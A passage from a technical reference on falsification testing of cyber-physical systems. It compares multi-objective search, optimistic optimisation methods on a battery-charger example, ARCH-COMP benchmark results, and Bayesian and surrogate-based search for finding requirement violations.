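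Researchers disagree about whether each requirement needs its own model. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) trains neural networks to propose test inputs, and reports that one network per requirement outperformed a single network for all of them. *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) also uses such a network but returns to a combined formula, on the grounds that taking requirements one after another repeats work. That objection applies to separate searches, but much less to separate models that learn from the same runs.

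### Pareto dominance

A search can also keep all the scores and compare runs without combining them. One run dominates another if it is at least as bad on every requirement and worse on at least one. The table shows the two made-up charger runs from the previous section and a third that finished in 6.3 hours and peaked at 37 °C:

| | Time component | Temperature component | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
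| Run A | 0.95 | 0.40 | Neither of the others |
| Run B | 0.78 | 0.78 | Run C |
| Run C | 0.70 | 0.60 | Neither of the others |

Run B took longer and got hotter than run C, so it dominates run C, and a search for violations can discard run C. Run A took longer than run B but stayed cooler, so neither dominates the other. Runs A and B form the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run dominates. The search keeps both as starting points, without needing to weigh temperature against time.

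Dominance does not depend on the limits. Run B is on the front although it meets both requirements. A charge that took 8.1 hours and peaked at 21.6 °C would miss the deadline but would be left off the front, because run A would dominate it. The tester therefore needs to check every run against the limits and store the violations separately, rather than treat the front as the list of failures.

A genetic algorithm can use dominance to decide which runs to breed from. It mixes and alters the parameters of the current runs and simulates the new combinations. It first keeps the runs on the front, then those that would be on the front if the first group were removed, and so on. With four or more objectives, researchers call this many-objective search.

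The main objection is that dominance rarely ranks one run above another when there are many requirements. Suppose the scores are independent and two runs are equally likely to be worse on each one. The chance that either run dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n requirements, which is 50% for two requirements but only 1.6% for seven. In a random group of 50 runs, about four or five would be on the front with two requirements and about 40 with seven, which would leave the algorithm little basis for choosing between them. Real scores are rarely independent, and dominance works better than these figures suggest when two requirements tend to fail together and worse when they conflict.

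Several methods reduce the problem. NSGA-III, a widely used many-objective genetic algorithm, breaks ties by favouring runs that represent different trade-offs. A search can also set a target for each requirement and keep the run that came closest to violating it, regardless of how that run did on the others. An archive stores successful runs, so the search can move on without losing them. In software testing, DynaMOSA goes further by focusing the search on the parts of a program that its tests have not yet reached. It is now the default algorithm in the test generator EvoSuite.

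Camilli and Mirandola combined NSGA-III with an archive to test a car's emergency braking for a pedestrian. In a preliminary test of 30 repetitions with 900 simulations each, their method found more violations than either random search or focused falsification. The method also analysed a probabilistic model of the scenario beforehand, so the advantage may not come from the many-objective search alone.

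### Targeting combinations of violations

Different combinations of violations can point to different faults. A car that collides while speeding may have a different problem from one that collides at a legal speed. In *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search* (2021), Luo, Zhang and colleagues call each combination a violation pattern. Their method, EMOOD, searches for as many patterns as possible.

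The test system was Mazda's prototype path planner, which chooses a car's route and speed. It had seven requirements, covering possible steering angles, a safe distance, the speed limit, red lights, lane keeping, and limits on changes in velocity and acceleration. Each is either met or violated, so there are 2⁷ = 128 patterns, including the one with no violations.

EMOOD first ranks the patterns by severity, then targets one at a time with NSGA-III. If the target is a collision at a legal speed, the search tries to reduce the distance to other cars while keeping the speed below the limit. Each round ends when it finds the pattern or uses up its share of the budget.

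If EMOOD has found a pattern, it then raises the priority of patterns that contain only some of the same violations. If it has failed to find the pattern, it lowers their priority. It chooses the next target by combining this estimate of likelihood with severity. The estimate is a heuristic and can be wrong. For example, if every collision in a scenario follows hard braking, a collision without hard braking is impossible, but EMOOD would still raise the priority of that pattern after finding the two violations together.

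The tests covered overtaking, with 15 parameters, and a right turn at a junction where traffic drives on the left, with 12. Each method simulated 20,000 scenarios per repetition, and there were ten repetitions. Besides random sampling, Luo and colleagues compared EMOOD with two simpler versions of itself:

| Method | Average patterns found, overtaking | Average patterns found, right turn |
|---|---|---|
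| Random sampling | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| Always target all seven violations | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Target patterns in order of severity | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD, with changing priorities | 30.7 | 28.8 |

In overtaking, most of the gain came from changing the target at all, and estimating likelihood added another 4.7 patterns. The advantage over random sampling was much smaller in the right turn, which has fewer parameters. EMOOD's extra computation took only minutes of a test lasting about 15 hours, and the guided searches finished sooner than random sampling because they produced more collisions, which end a simulation early.

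Across all repetitions, the four methods together found 43 patterns in overtaking and 42 in the right turn. EMOOD found all but one in each. The patterns that none of the methods found may be impossible, or the methods may have missed them. The comparison covers only one planner and no competing method from another team.

A pattern can help with debugging. In one right turn, the car slightly exceeded the speed limit of 16.67 m/s, then braked and turned too sharply while avoiding one vehicle and hit another, breaking four requirements in all. Luo and colleagues suspected that the planner gave too little weight to speeding, so they increased the penalty and reran the scenario. The car then violated no requirements. This supports their diagnosis for this scenario, although the change could still cause trouble in others.

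FITEST, which Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues published in 2018, applies many-objective search to failures caused by interactions between driving features. For example, cruise control may send a command to accelerate while emergency braking sends one to stop. Even if each feature passes its own tests, the car could still fail because the software prioritises the wrong command. A search for such failures has to create situations in which several features are active at once and the car has a reasonable chance to respond. Luo and colleagues adopted two starting conditions also used in the earlier work: the vehicles begin a safe distance apart, and the tested car is far enough from the traffic light to react.

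### Choosing by the violation patterns wanted

The charger can fail in three ways: it can be late, too hot, or both. In general, n requirements can be violated in 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 127 for seven requirements and about 34 billion for 35. Before choosing a search, the engineer should decide which combinations would lead to different repairs.

If the aim is to find any violation, a merged score is usually enough. If the aim is to violate each requirement at least once, the evidence favours starting with extreme values and random sampling, and checking every run against all the requirements. This may already violate many of them. The remaining simulations can then target the requirements not yet violated, using focused search if each depends on only a few of many inputs, or separate surrogate models if simulations are slow. The charger needs none of this, because a plain grid is small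 enough to run in full and the monitor can record both scores on each run.

Searching for combinations of violations is worthwhile for a handful of requirements whose violations may share a cause. With dozens of requirements, there would be too many combinations to search them all, so the engineer would have to specify which ones are of interest.

For any search method, the number of distinct violation patterns found is a better measure than the number of violating runs. A search that returns 500 charges that were both late and too hot has found one pattern, while a search that returns one charge that was only late and another that was only too hot has found two. This count can still miss differences, because runs with the same pattern may come from separate failure regions and have different causes.

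## Searching by dividing up the parameter space

Once each run has a single score, the search method selects which configuration to simulate next. Grujic and colleagues used optimistic optimisation, a family of methods that divide the parameter space into cells and keep splitting the cells that might contain the highest scores. They tried four of these methods (DOO, SOO, HOO and POO) on the charger and compared them with uniform random sampling.

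### Cells and upper bounds

All four methods start with the whole parameter space as one cell. Grujic and colleagues rescaled both parameters to run from 0 to 1, so that the full 45 °C range of ambient temperature counts as much as the full 90 A range of current. Each split cuts a cell in half across its longest side, so a complete set of cells at depth *h* has 2^*h* members. The cells form a tree whose leaves are the cells that have not been split.

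DOO (deterministic optimistic optimisation) simulates the configuration at the centre of each cell and computes an upper bound for the cell:

*b = κ(centre) + δ(h)*

Here *κ(centre)* is the criticality score at the centre, and *δ(h)* is an allowance for how much higher the score might be elsewhere in the cell. The score can rise less within a smaller cell, so the allowance shrinks with depth. For the charger, Grujic and colleagues used *δ(h) = ν · ρ^h*. They set *ν* to 1, because no two scores can differ by more than that, and tried ten values of *ρ* between 0.1 and 0.99. With *ρ* = 0.5, the allowance is 0.5 at depth 1, 0.25 at depth 2 and 0.125 at depth 3.

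At each step, DOO splits the leaf with the highest bound and simulates the centres of the two halves. A leaf can have a high bound because its centre scored high, or because it is large and might contain a point that scores higher than its centre.

The table below shows DOO splitting the charger's parameter space four times, with *ρ* = 0.5. The scores are made up but, like the real ones, rise towards high temperature and high current.

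| Split | Cell that DOO splits | New centres | Scores | Upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole space | 6.25 °C, 55 A | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| | | 28.75 °C, 55 A | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Hot half | 28.75 °C, 32.5 A | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| | | 28.75 °C, 77.5 A | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Cold half | 6.25 °C, 32.5 A | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| | | 6.25 °C, 77.5 A | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 4 | Hot, high-current quarter | 23.1 °C, 77.5 A | 0.66 | 0.785 |
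| | | 34.4 °C, 77.5 A | 0.76 | 0.885 |

The third split shows the effect of the allowance. The cold half had the lowest score so far, 0.56, but it was twice the size of the other leaves, and its larger allowance gave it the highest bound, 1.06. Splitting it produced two smaller cells with bounds of 0.67 and 0.87, so DOO would next return to the hot side and split the cell centred on 34.4 °C and 77.5 A, which had a bound of 0.885. After that split, DOO would have used nine simulations, one for the whole space and two for each split.

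*Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness* (Munos, 2011) presented DOO and proved how close it gets to the highest score in the space, *f\**. If the allowance is large enough, the cell containing the configuration that scores *f\** always has a bound of at least *f\**. DOO splits the leaf with the highest bound, so it never splits one whose bound is below *f\**. Whenever DOO splits a cell at depth *h*, the score at the cell's centre is therefore within *δ(h)* of the maximum. With *ρ* = 0.5, one split at depth 10 means that DOO has found a run within 0.001 of the worst possible. The guarantee concerns a single worst run, whereas Grujic and colleagues wanted to cover the whole set of violations.

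### When the allowance is unknown or the scores are noisy

To set the allowance correctly, an engineer has to know how fast the score can change, which is usually unknown. SOO (simultaneous optimistic optimisation), which Munos introduced in the same paper, needs no allowance. It sweeps through the tree from the largest leaves to the smallest. At each depth, it splits the leaf with the highest score, unless a cell it split earlier in the sweep scored higher.

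After the four splits in the table, the next SOO sweep would start at depth 2 and split the cold, high-current cell, which scored 0.62. It would then split the cell that scored 0.76 at depth 3, assuming neither new half scored higher. DOO would have split only the 0.76 cell. The idea behind SOO is to split, in one sweep, every leaf that would have the highest bound under some choice of allowance. The engineer still has to set a maximum depth, which grows with the number of splits. A higher maximum lets the search go deep in a few places instead of spreading widely. *Derivative-Free & Order-Robust Optimisation*, from 2019, lists a later method, SequOOL, as an improvement on SOO for scores without noise.

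DOO and SOO both trust every score. If the simulator includes randomness, such as sensor noise or unpredictable drivers, one high score may be luck. HOO (hierarchical optimistic optimisation), which Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, developed for this case, averages the scores of all the runs within a cell and adds a second allowance:

*U = average score + √(2 · ln n / T) + ν · ρ^h*

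Here *n* is the total number of runs and *T* is the number that fell within the cell. The cell's final bound is the lower of *U* and the higher of its two halves' bounds. To choose a run, HOO starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the half with the higher bound. When it reaches a cell without any runs, it simulates a point there, chosen at random in the charger study.

HOO's allowance for noise is large. After 4,000 runs, it is 0.41 for a cell that contains 100 of those runs and 0.13 for a cell that contains 1,000. The charger model is deterministic, so the exploration HOO does to guard against noise is unnecessary. Grujic and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely fair comparison with DOO would remove the allowance.

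Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization*, used a version of HOO on a problem with real noise. In their simulated traffic, cars decide at random whether to speed up, cruise or brake, and the search looks for the starting positions and speeds with the highest probability of a collision. A single run shows only whether a collision occurred, but the average over many runs estimates a probability, which can change gradually from one starting position to the next. Their version therefore simulates each chosen starting point in a batch of several runs before moving on. With 800,000 runs in total, raising the batch size from 10 to 100 cut the computing time from 2,568 to 506 seconds, and the highest collision probability found stayed at about 0.975. With batches of 6,400, the tree had only 116 cells and the highest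 probability found fell to 0.894.

HOO still needs a value of *ρ*. POO (parallel optimistic optimisation) runs several copies of HOO with different values, then picks the copy with the best average score. Grill, Valko and Munos (2026) proved in *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness*, which first appeared in 2015, that POO's guaranteed error after *n* runs is, ignoring a constant factor, at most √(ln *n*) times that of HOO with the best settings, or about 2.9 times for 4,000 runs. The copies can also share results. In an experiment with 100 copies, only two on average needed a new run at each step, and the rest reused runs that other copies had already made. Grujic and colleagues also used this kind of sharing.

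### 4,000 runs on the charger

Each method had 4,000 simulations per setting. Grujic and colleagues repeated uniform random sampling five times and found between 24 and 32 violations, with an average of 29.4, or about 0.7% of the runs. All the guided methods found many more, at every setting:

| *ρ* | Head start for large cells | HOO | POO | DOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 2,064 | 2,023 | 3,985 |
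| 0.2 | 0.00 | 2,041 | 1,774 | 3,981 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1,930 | 1,676 | 3,979 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 1,874 | 1,255 | 3,967 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1,576 | 980 | 3,965 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1,008 | 905 | 3,957 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 579 | 787 | 3,937 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 422 | 811 | 3,933 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 633 | 801 | 3,641 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 2,132 | 1,036 | 3,985 |

For POO, *ρ* is the highest value given to any copy. SOO, which has no *ρ*, found 3,163 violations with the lowest of four depth limits and 3,177 with each of the other three, which were too high to affect the search.

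The differences between settings are not due to chance, because DOO and SOO give the same result every time, and in five repetitions of HOO with *ρ* = 0.3 the count had a standard deviation of only 16.

HOO found the most violations at the lowest and highest values of *ρ*. The second column suggests why. It shows the allowance at depth 5 minus the allowance at depth 15, which is how much lower a large cell can score than one about a thousandth of its size and still have an equal bound. Both allowances are close to zero when *ρ* is low and close to 1 when it is 0.99, so large cells get little advantage and the search goes wherever the scores are already high. At values in between, large unexplored cells have more of an advantage, and the search uses more of its runs on them. This matches the counts only roughly, since HOO found the fewest violations at 0.8 but the difference in allowance is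 largest at 0.9.

So HOO generally found the most violations at the settings where it explored least. For a score with a bounded slope and two parameters, Bubeck and colleagues' formula gives *ρ* = 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71. Near that value, HOO found only 579 violations. Grujic and colleagues describe the setting with 2,132 violations as the best performer, which is true if the aim is to collect violations.

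POO was less sensitive to the setting than HOO. With a highest *ρ* of 0.1, it created a single copy and behaved like ordinary HOO. With 0.99, it created 512 copies, only some of them well suited to finding violations, and its count was about half HOO's. It beat HOO only at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where HOO was weakest.

The methods also differed in how soon they found violations. DOO reached the failure region after very few runs, and at most settings nearly every later run produced a violation. All the HOO settings performed about equally for about the first 1,300 runs, probably because the allowance for noise was still larger than the differences between them.

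### Why DOO's count misleads

At *ρ* = 0.1, 3,985 of DOO's 4,000 runs broke a requirement. The other 15 are the only evidence of where the charger is safe, and they are too few to locate the edge of the failure region. Grujic and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. DOO kept sampling the hottest, highest-current corner, where scores are close to 1, and barely sampled the transition between safe and unsafe conditions.

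This behaviour follows from the selection rule. Compare a leaf at the edge of the failure region, which scores 0.8, with a leaf in the corner that scores 1, as every charge still unfinished after nine hours does. If the edge leaf is at depth *i* and the corner leaf at depth *j*, DOO chooses the edge leaf first only if

*0.8 + ρ^i > 1 + ρ^j*, or *ρ^i − ρ^j > 0.2*

If the two leaves are the same size, the left side of the second inequality is zero and the corner leaf always wins. An edge leaf can win only if it is much larger.

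With *ρ* = 0.5, the edge leaf's allowance has to exceed 0.2, which is possible only at depth 2 or less. A cell at depth 2 covers a quarter of the parameter space, while the whole failure region covers about 0.7%. DOO therefore stops dividing the cells on the edge long before they are small enough to show where the edge is.

With *ρ* = 0.99, the allowance shrinks so slowly that DOO could in principle split edge leaves down to depth 160, but in practice it never gets to them. An edge leaf at depth 10 has a bound of 0.8 + 0.904 = 1.704. Corner leaves that score 1 have higher bounds down to depth 34, so DOO splits those first. At that depth the whole space contains 17 billion cells, so even a corner covering 0.1% of it would contain 17 million.

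Saturation makes this worse, because a leaf that scores exactly 1 has a bound above 1 however small it is. DOO never runs out of such leaves to split. If the 3,985 violations were spread evenly over the failure region, they would be about 0.06 °C and 0.12 A apart, and in the corner they must have been closer still. A battery engineer has no use for that resolution. (Nor does the share of violating runs, 99.6%, indicate how often the charger fails in use, since DOO chose the conditions.)

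Limiting the depth would be a simple remedy, though Grujic and colleagues did not try this with DOO. At depth 12, a cell measures 0.7 °C by 1.4 A, and the failure region contains only about 29 such cells. Once DOO had reached them all, it would have to move on to the next-highest bounds, many of them at the edge. The limits in the SOO trials were too loose to have this effect, since even the lowest allowed the tree to reach a depth of about 95 by the end.

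SOO still covered the edge better than DOO, because every sweep begins with the largest leaves, regardless of score. About 820 of its 4,000 runs met both requirements. Grujic and colleagues judged from plots of the runs, without a numerical measure of coverage, that SOO, HOO and POO all gave a sufficiently precise picture of the failure region. They suggest starting with SOO or POO for a new system. SOO is the natural choice for a deterministic model like the charger.

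### Is the charger's score smooth enough?

The guarantee for DOO requires the score to fall gradually from its maximum. Munos states the condition as *f(x\*) − f(x) ≤ ℓ(x, x\*)*, where *x\** is a configuration with the highest score and *ℓ* measures how far apart two configurations are. The condition needs to hold around only one such maximum, and it limits only how fast the score falls from there.

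Grujic and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the charger's score has a bounded slope everywhere, because they do not expect small changes in the conditions to affect the results abruptly.

The controller can in fact produce jumps, because it pauses charging at one battery temperature and resumes at a slightly lower one. With no current flowing, the battery equation from the start of this reference gives the length of the pause:

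*pause = τ · ln[(T_pause − T_amb) / (T_resume − T_amb)]*

where *τ = m · c / (A · h)* describes how slowly the battery cools. Suppose that charging pauses at 50 °C and resumes at 48 °C, that *τ* is three hours and that the ambient temperature is 40 °C. The pause then lasts 3 · ln(10/8) hours, or about 40 minutes. Now take two almost identical runs, one in which the battery peaks at 49.99 °C and one in which it just touches 50 °C. The first never pauses and finishes in 7 hours. The second finishes in about 7.7 hours and misses the deadline. The time component differs by 0.07 between them, and it would do so however close together the two configurations were.

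A jump of this kind probably does no harm to DOO here. The condition restricts only how far the score falls below its maximum as the configuration moves away from *x\**. If the highest scores fill a sizeable corner, *x\** can be a point well inside it. The score then drops only at the corner's edge, some distance from *x\**, so the condition can still hold. Bubeck and colleagues note that HOO's version of the condition can also hold for scores with jumps. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that these methods suit the charger, but not on the grounds that its score cannot jump.

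At *ρ* = 0.1, DOO found 3,985 violations even though its guarantee does not apply, so the high counts don't prove smoothness. The allowance at depth 3 is only 0.001. One cell at that depth contains the hot, high-current corner, where scores are close to 1. The failure region is so small that the centre of this cell must lie outside it and score below 0.8, which makes an allowance of 0.001 far too small. DOO found the violations because the score happens to rise towards the corner, so following the higher scores leads there. Munos warns that with too small an allowance, the search may settle on a local maximum, but the charger doesn't seem to have a misleading one.

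Systems that use machine learning for perception are more likely to fail suddenly within a narrow range of conditions because, as Neurohr and colleagues warn, a tiny change in the input can flip a classification. For example, suppose a car with automatic braking is tested over a 90-degree range of sun angles. At most angles it stops comfortably for a pedestrian and scores 0.4. Towards one end of the range, glare delays the braking a little and the score rises gently to 0.6. But in a band 0.1 degrees wide somewhere in the middle, the camera misses the pedestrian altogether and the car hits them.

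DOO detects that band only if a cell's centre falls inside it. With *ρ* = 0.5, a cell that scores 0.4 has a bound of 0.525 at depth 3. That is lower than the bound of any cell near the 0.6 peak, so DOO never splits it. DOO keeps splitting cells around the glare instead, and misses the collision inside a cell 11 degrees wide. A grid of slightly more than 900 evenly spaced runs would have found it.

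Neurohr and colleagues note that optimisers may miss a separate part of the failing region, and suggest running them repeatedly with different starting points or step lengths. DOO would choose the same cells again if rerun unchanged, so the tester has to move the cell boundaries, for example by changing the limits of the parameter space, or use a larger allowance.

### From the charger to harder problems

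The charger's only failure region is in a corner of the parameter space. Testing the four corners would take four runs and would include the hottest, highest-current configuration. DOO simulates only the centres of cells, so it has to split cells repeatedly to get close to the corner. If the failure region takes up about the same fraction of each range, roughly 8%, the centre of the corner cell first falls inside it at depth 6. Reaching that depth takes at least 13 runs, even if DOO always splits the corner cell. Grujic and colleagues say that their methods would work equally well wherever the failure is, provided that the assumptions hold. That follows from how the methods work, but a test with a failure in the middle of the space would have been more convincing.

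The charger's failures are also about 7,000 times as frequent as the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the study. Rarity alone need not slow DOO much. If the failing corner covered only a millionth of the space and the score still rose steadily towards it, DOO could reach it at depth 18, after as few as 37 runs, whereas random sampling would need about a million on average. DOO would lose this advantage if the score did not rise towards the failure. The charger experiment shows how well these methods follow a rising score, but not how often the score rises towards rare failures in well-engineered systems.

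Two parameters are very few for a cell-based method. With ten, halving every range once gives 1,024 cells, and simulating every centre down to that depth would take 2,047 runs, about half the charger's budget. DOO avoids splitting most of the tree if the scores rule out large cells early, but it needs an allowance that shrinks slowly enough for the number of parameters. The formula from Bubeck and colleagues gives a *ρ* of about 0.93 for ten parameters.

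Musavi and colleagues tested their version of HOO on larger problems, using driving scenarios with up to eight uncertain starting conditions. They also tested it on artificial peaks of different widths and compared it with PlasmaLab, an established tool for checking systems with random behaviour. PlasmaLab did better with few runs, and HOO overtook it as the number grew. On the narrowest peak, HOO needed far fewer runs than PlasmaLab to get close to the maximum. The part of that peak above half its height covered about 0.07% of the space, a tenth of the share that fails in the charger. But these simulations were very fast, taking less than a millisecond each in the test with 800,000 runs. At one minute per run, the same search would take about 18 months on a single computer.

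## Choosing among the other search methods

Splitting the space into cells suits the charger's two parameters, but a drive described by ten control points usually needs another method. Some methods use the scores directly to decide what to try next. Others learn an approximation of the system that runs faster, choose each input while the simulation is running, or ask a language model for suggestions. Developers of falsification tools compare many of these methods in the annual ARCH-COMP competition.

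### The competition and its yardstick

Eight tools took part in 2026. Khandait and colleagues report results on seven engineering models: the automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, five cars in a line, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. There were also five artificial models, which *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had introduced because the field had too few benchmarks. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, of up to 1,500 simulations each. On five of the engineering models, teams could choose their own input format, use a fixed one, or enter results for both. In the fixed format, inputs stay constant for set periods and then jump. The fuel controller and the artificial models allowed only the fixed format, and the aircraft test varied only the starting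 conditions.

The teams ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs they found. Tanmay Khandait, who also belongs to one of the competing teams, then ran the submissions through a separate reference checker. It tests whether each input is within the permitted range, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. The checker could not confirm some violations from FalCAuN, which ignores what signals do between samples. It also rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because throttle angles just below the forbidden 61.2 degrees had been rounded to exactly 61.2 in the results file. The checker does not yet cover the aircraft or the artificial models.

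Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. Some teams entered only part of the benchmark, and some tools needed time-consuming tuning for each experiment. The published averages also count only successful trials, so a tool that succeeds in one trial after 50 runs looks faster than a tool that succeeds in ten trials after an average of 60 runs each.

Uniform random sampling is a baseline for all the tools. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tabulate the 2025 results for 21 requirements with a free choice of input format. Random sampling found violations of 12 requirements in every trial, three in only some trials, and six in none. The hardest of the 12 took 251 runs on average. Falsifying half of this benchmark is therefore little evidence that a new method is better than random sampling.

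Random sampling never broke the transmission's 120 mph limit, but randomly trying corners of the parameter space, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum, would eventually break it. The limit applies for 20 seconds, so only the first four throttle points and the first two brake points of the ten-parameter drive matter. Full throttle and no braking at those six points breaks the limit. One in 64 (2⁶) corners has this combination, so finding one would take about 64 runs on average. Ramezani recommends a mixture of corners and random points as the baseline that an optimiser should have to beat.

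The table shows results from 2026 for the transmission with the fixed input format. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, ARIsTEO a surrogate model, CRLFal reinforcement learning and GLLMPro a language model. Each entry gives the average number of simulations in successful trials, with the number of successful trials in brackets if there were fewer than ten.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
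|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 s | Never | Never | Never | 30.7 | 1 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 18.8 | 83.4 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 1 |
| First gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 20.5 | 85.9 | 13.5 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Fourth gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 47.9 | 119.0 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 161.0 |
| Below 35 mph for 4 s if revs stay low | 156.6 | 130.9 | 269.9 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| Below 50 mph for 8 s if revs stay low | 472.2 | 293.6 (9) | 981.8 (4) | 53.3 | 316.7 (9) |
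| Below 65 mph for 20 s if revs stay low | 326.8 | 228.5 | 568.3 (6) | 34.6 | 239.1 (8) |

On the two gear requirements, no tool in this comparison beat random sampling by much more than a factor of two. The input format mattered more, since random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in only one of ten trials with a free choice of format, but in every trial with the fixed format.

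### Following the scores directly

Simulated annealing changes one current configuration slightly at each step and sometimes accepts a worse result. It needs only scores and almost no computation of its own. The temperature T, which controls how often it accepts a worse result, has to suit the scale of the scores. If T is 1 and the margins are in rpm, the method will almost never accept a rise of 50 rpm.

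Annealing can be slow on easy requirements because each test resembles the last, whereas random sampling tries a completely different drive every time. This may be why ATheNA took four times as many runs as random sampling to break the rpm limit. It did better than random sampling on the 35 and 65 mph requirements, though probably partly because of its hand-written scores.

Evolutionary search works with a group of configurations. A genetic algorithm produces new ones from the best of the group, while CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws them from a bell-shaped distribution. After simulating a whole generation, CMA-ES ranks the runs, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and stretches it in the directions where they lay. If the best runs all combined more throttle with less braking, the next generation will extend further in that direction.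 With ten parameters, the usual setting is ten runs per generation, so 1,500 runs allow 150 generations. A tester with several computers can simulate each generation in parallel. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, rescaling the scores has no effect as long as their order stays the same. On a plateau, however, all the runs tie and the distribution drifts at random.

ForeSee's developers offer only CMA-ES as the optimiser in their tool because, in their experience, it outperforms the alternatives. However, *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of four methods, including CMA-ES and simulated annealing, in which the best was SNOBFIT, which fits simple local models around the points it has already tried.

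SNOBFIT tends to move towards the corners of the space when the score gives it no direction. This led Ramezani and her co-workers to develop line-search falsification, which tries extreme values deliberately. It starts from three points, which may be corners, and draws a line through one of them in a random direction to the edges of the space. It then looks for lower scores along the line, including at its ends. For example, if a line passes through 60% throttle and 30% brake, and one rises by as much as the other falls, its ends are at 90% throttle with no brake and 90% brake with no throttle. If the search stalls, a new line can take it away from a local minimum.

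Line search did better than SNOBFIT on the benchmarks, and Ramezani found it the strongest method overall in her comparisons. It needs bounds that represent conditions the system could really meet, because many of its tests will lie on them. It is less suited to finding violations in a small region well inside the bounds. It also doesn't build a model of the score, so it makes limited use of earlier runs, which is a drawback when each run takes an hour.

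### One step of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each run. It fits a surrogate model of the score, usually a Gaussian process. An acquisition function then uses the model's prediction and uncertainty to estimate how useful it would be to simulate each untried configuration.

Suppose a test varies only the moment, between 0 and 10 seconds, at which a car brakes in front of the tested car. The score is the smallest margin, in metres, above the safe distance. Braking at 2 seconds left a margin of 6 m, and braking at 5 seconds left 3 m. The engineer assumes an average margin of 4.5 m, a standard deviation of 3 m, and a correlation of *exp(−d²/8)* between runs whose braking moments differ by *d* seconds. All these numbers are made up. The prediction for a new moment is

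*μ = m + kᵀ K⁻¹ (f − m)* and *σ² = s² − kᵀ K⁻¹ k*

Here *m* is the assumed average, *s* is the assumed standard deviation and *f* is the list of measured margins. *K* contains the covariances among the earlier runs, and *k* contains the covariances between each earlier run and the new one. As the new moment gets closer to that of an earlier run, the prediction gets closer to the margin measured in that run and *σ* gets smaller.

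A common acquisition function is the expected improvement described earlier. With *τ* as the best score so far (3 m here) and *z = (τ − μ)/σ*, it is

*EI = (τ − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution and *φ* its density. For three possible braking moments, the calculation gives:

| Braking moment | Predicted margin μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of a margin below 3 m | Expected improvement | Chance of a violation |
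|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 2.83 m | 0.67 m | 60% | 0.36 m | Below 0.01% |
| 7 s | 3.25 m | 2.34 m | 46% | 0.81 m | 8.2% |
| 9 s | 4.20 m | 2.97 m | 34% | 0.68 m | 7.8% |

Expected improvement selects 7 seconds. The 5.5-second run is the most likely to improve on the 3 m margin, but probably only by a little, because it is so close to a run that left exactly that margin. An acquisition function based only on the probability of improvement would select the 5.5-second run. The method then simulates the 7-second run, adds the result to the model and repeats the calculation.

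Falsification aims to find a margin below zero, not just a lower margin than before, so the last column is closer to that aim. Ramezani and colleagues adapted the chance-of-improvement rule to emphasise failures more. They found that the choice of acquisition function noticeably changed the number of simulations needed on some benchmark problems.

Bayesian optimisation is most useful when there are few parameters and each run takes a lot of time or computing power. Ramezani puts the standard method's limit at about 15 parameters, because the model needs more runs to cover a larger space and its calculations slow down as runs accumulate. The model is also less useful when the score is flat or full of jumps.

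A variant called TuRBO fits its model only within a box around the best run so far. It doubles the sides of the box after a series of improvements, halves them after a series of failures, and starts again elsewhere when the box gets too small. Ramezani and colleagues found that TuRBO helped significantly on hard benchmark problems and outperformed line search on some of them. Another variant, πBO, multiplies the acquisition function by the engineer's own estimate of where violations are likely. The estimate helped most when few simulations were allowed, and πBO can eventually overcome a wrong estimate.

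### Searching an approximation of the system

A Gaussian process usually approximates only the score. Other surrogates approximate the system's signals, so the search can simulate whole drives cheaply. ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours per run. In the competition, it predicted each output from recent outputs and inputs with an equation of the form

*y(t) = a₁ · y(t−1) + a₂ · y(t−2) + b₁ · u(t−2) + b₂ · u(t−3)*

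where *y* is the output, *u* the input and *t* counts time steps. ARIsTEO fits the coefficients to one real simulation, searches the surrogate for a violation, and runs the resulting input on the real model. If the violation turns out to be false, ARIsTEO uses that run to improve the surrogate and searches again.

An equation this simple cannot represent gear changes, which may explain ARIsTEO's poor results on the 50 and 65 mph requirements. On the five cars in a line, ARIsTEO did about as well as random sampling for several requirements. It makes most sense to use ARIsTEO when a real run takes so long that even a crude surrogate saves time.

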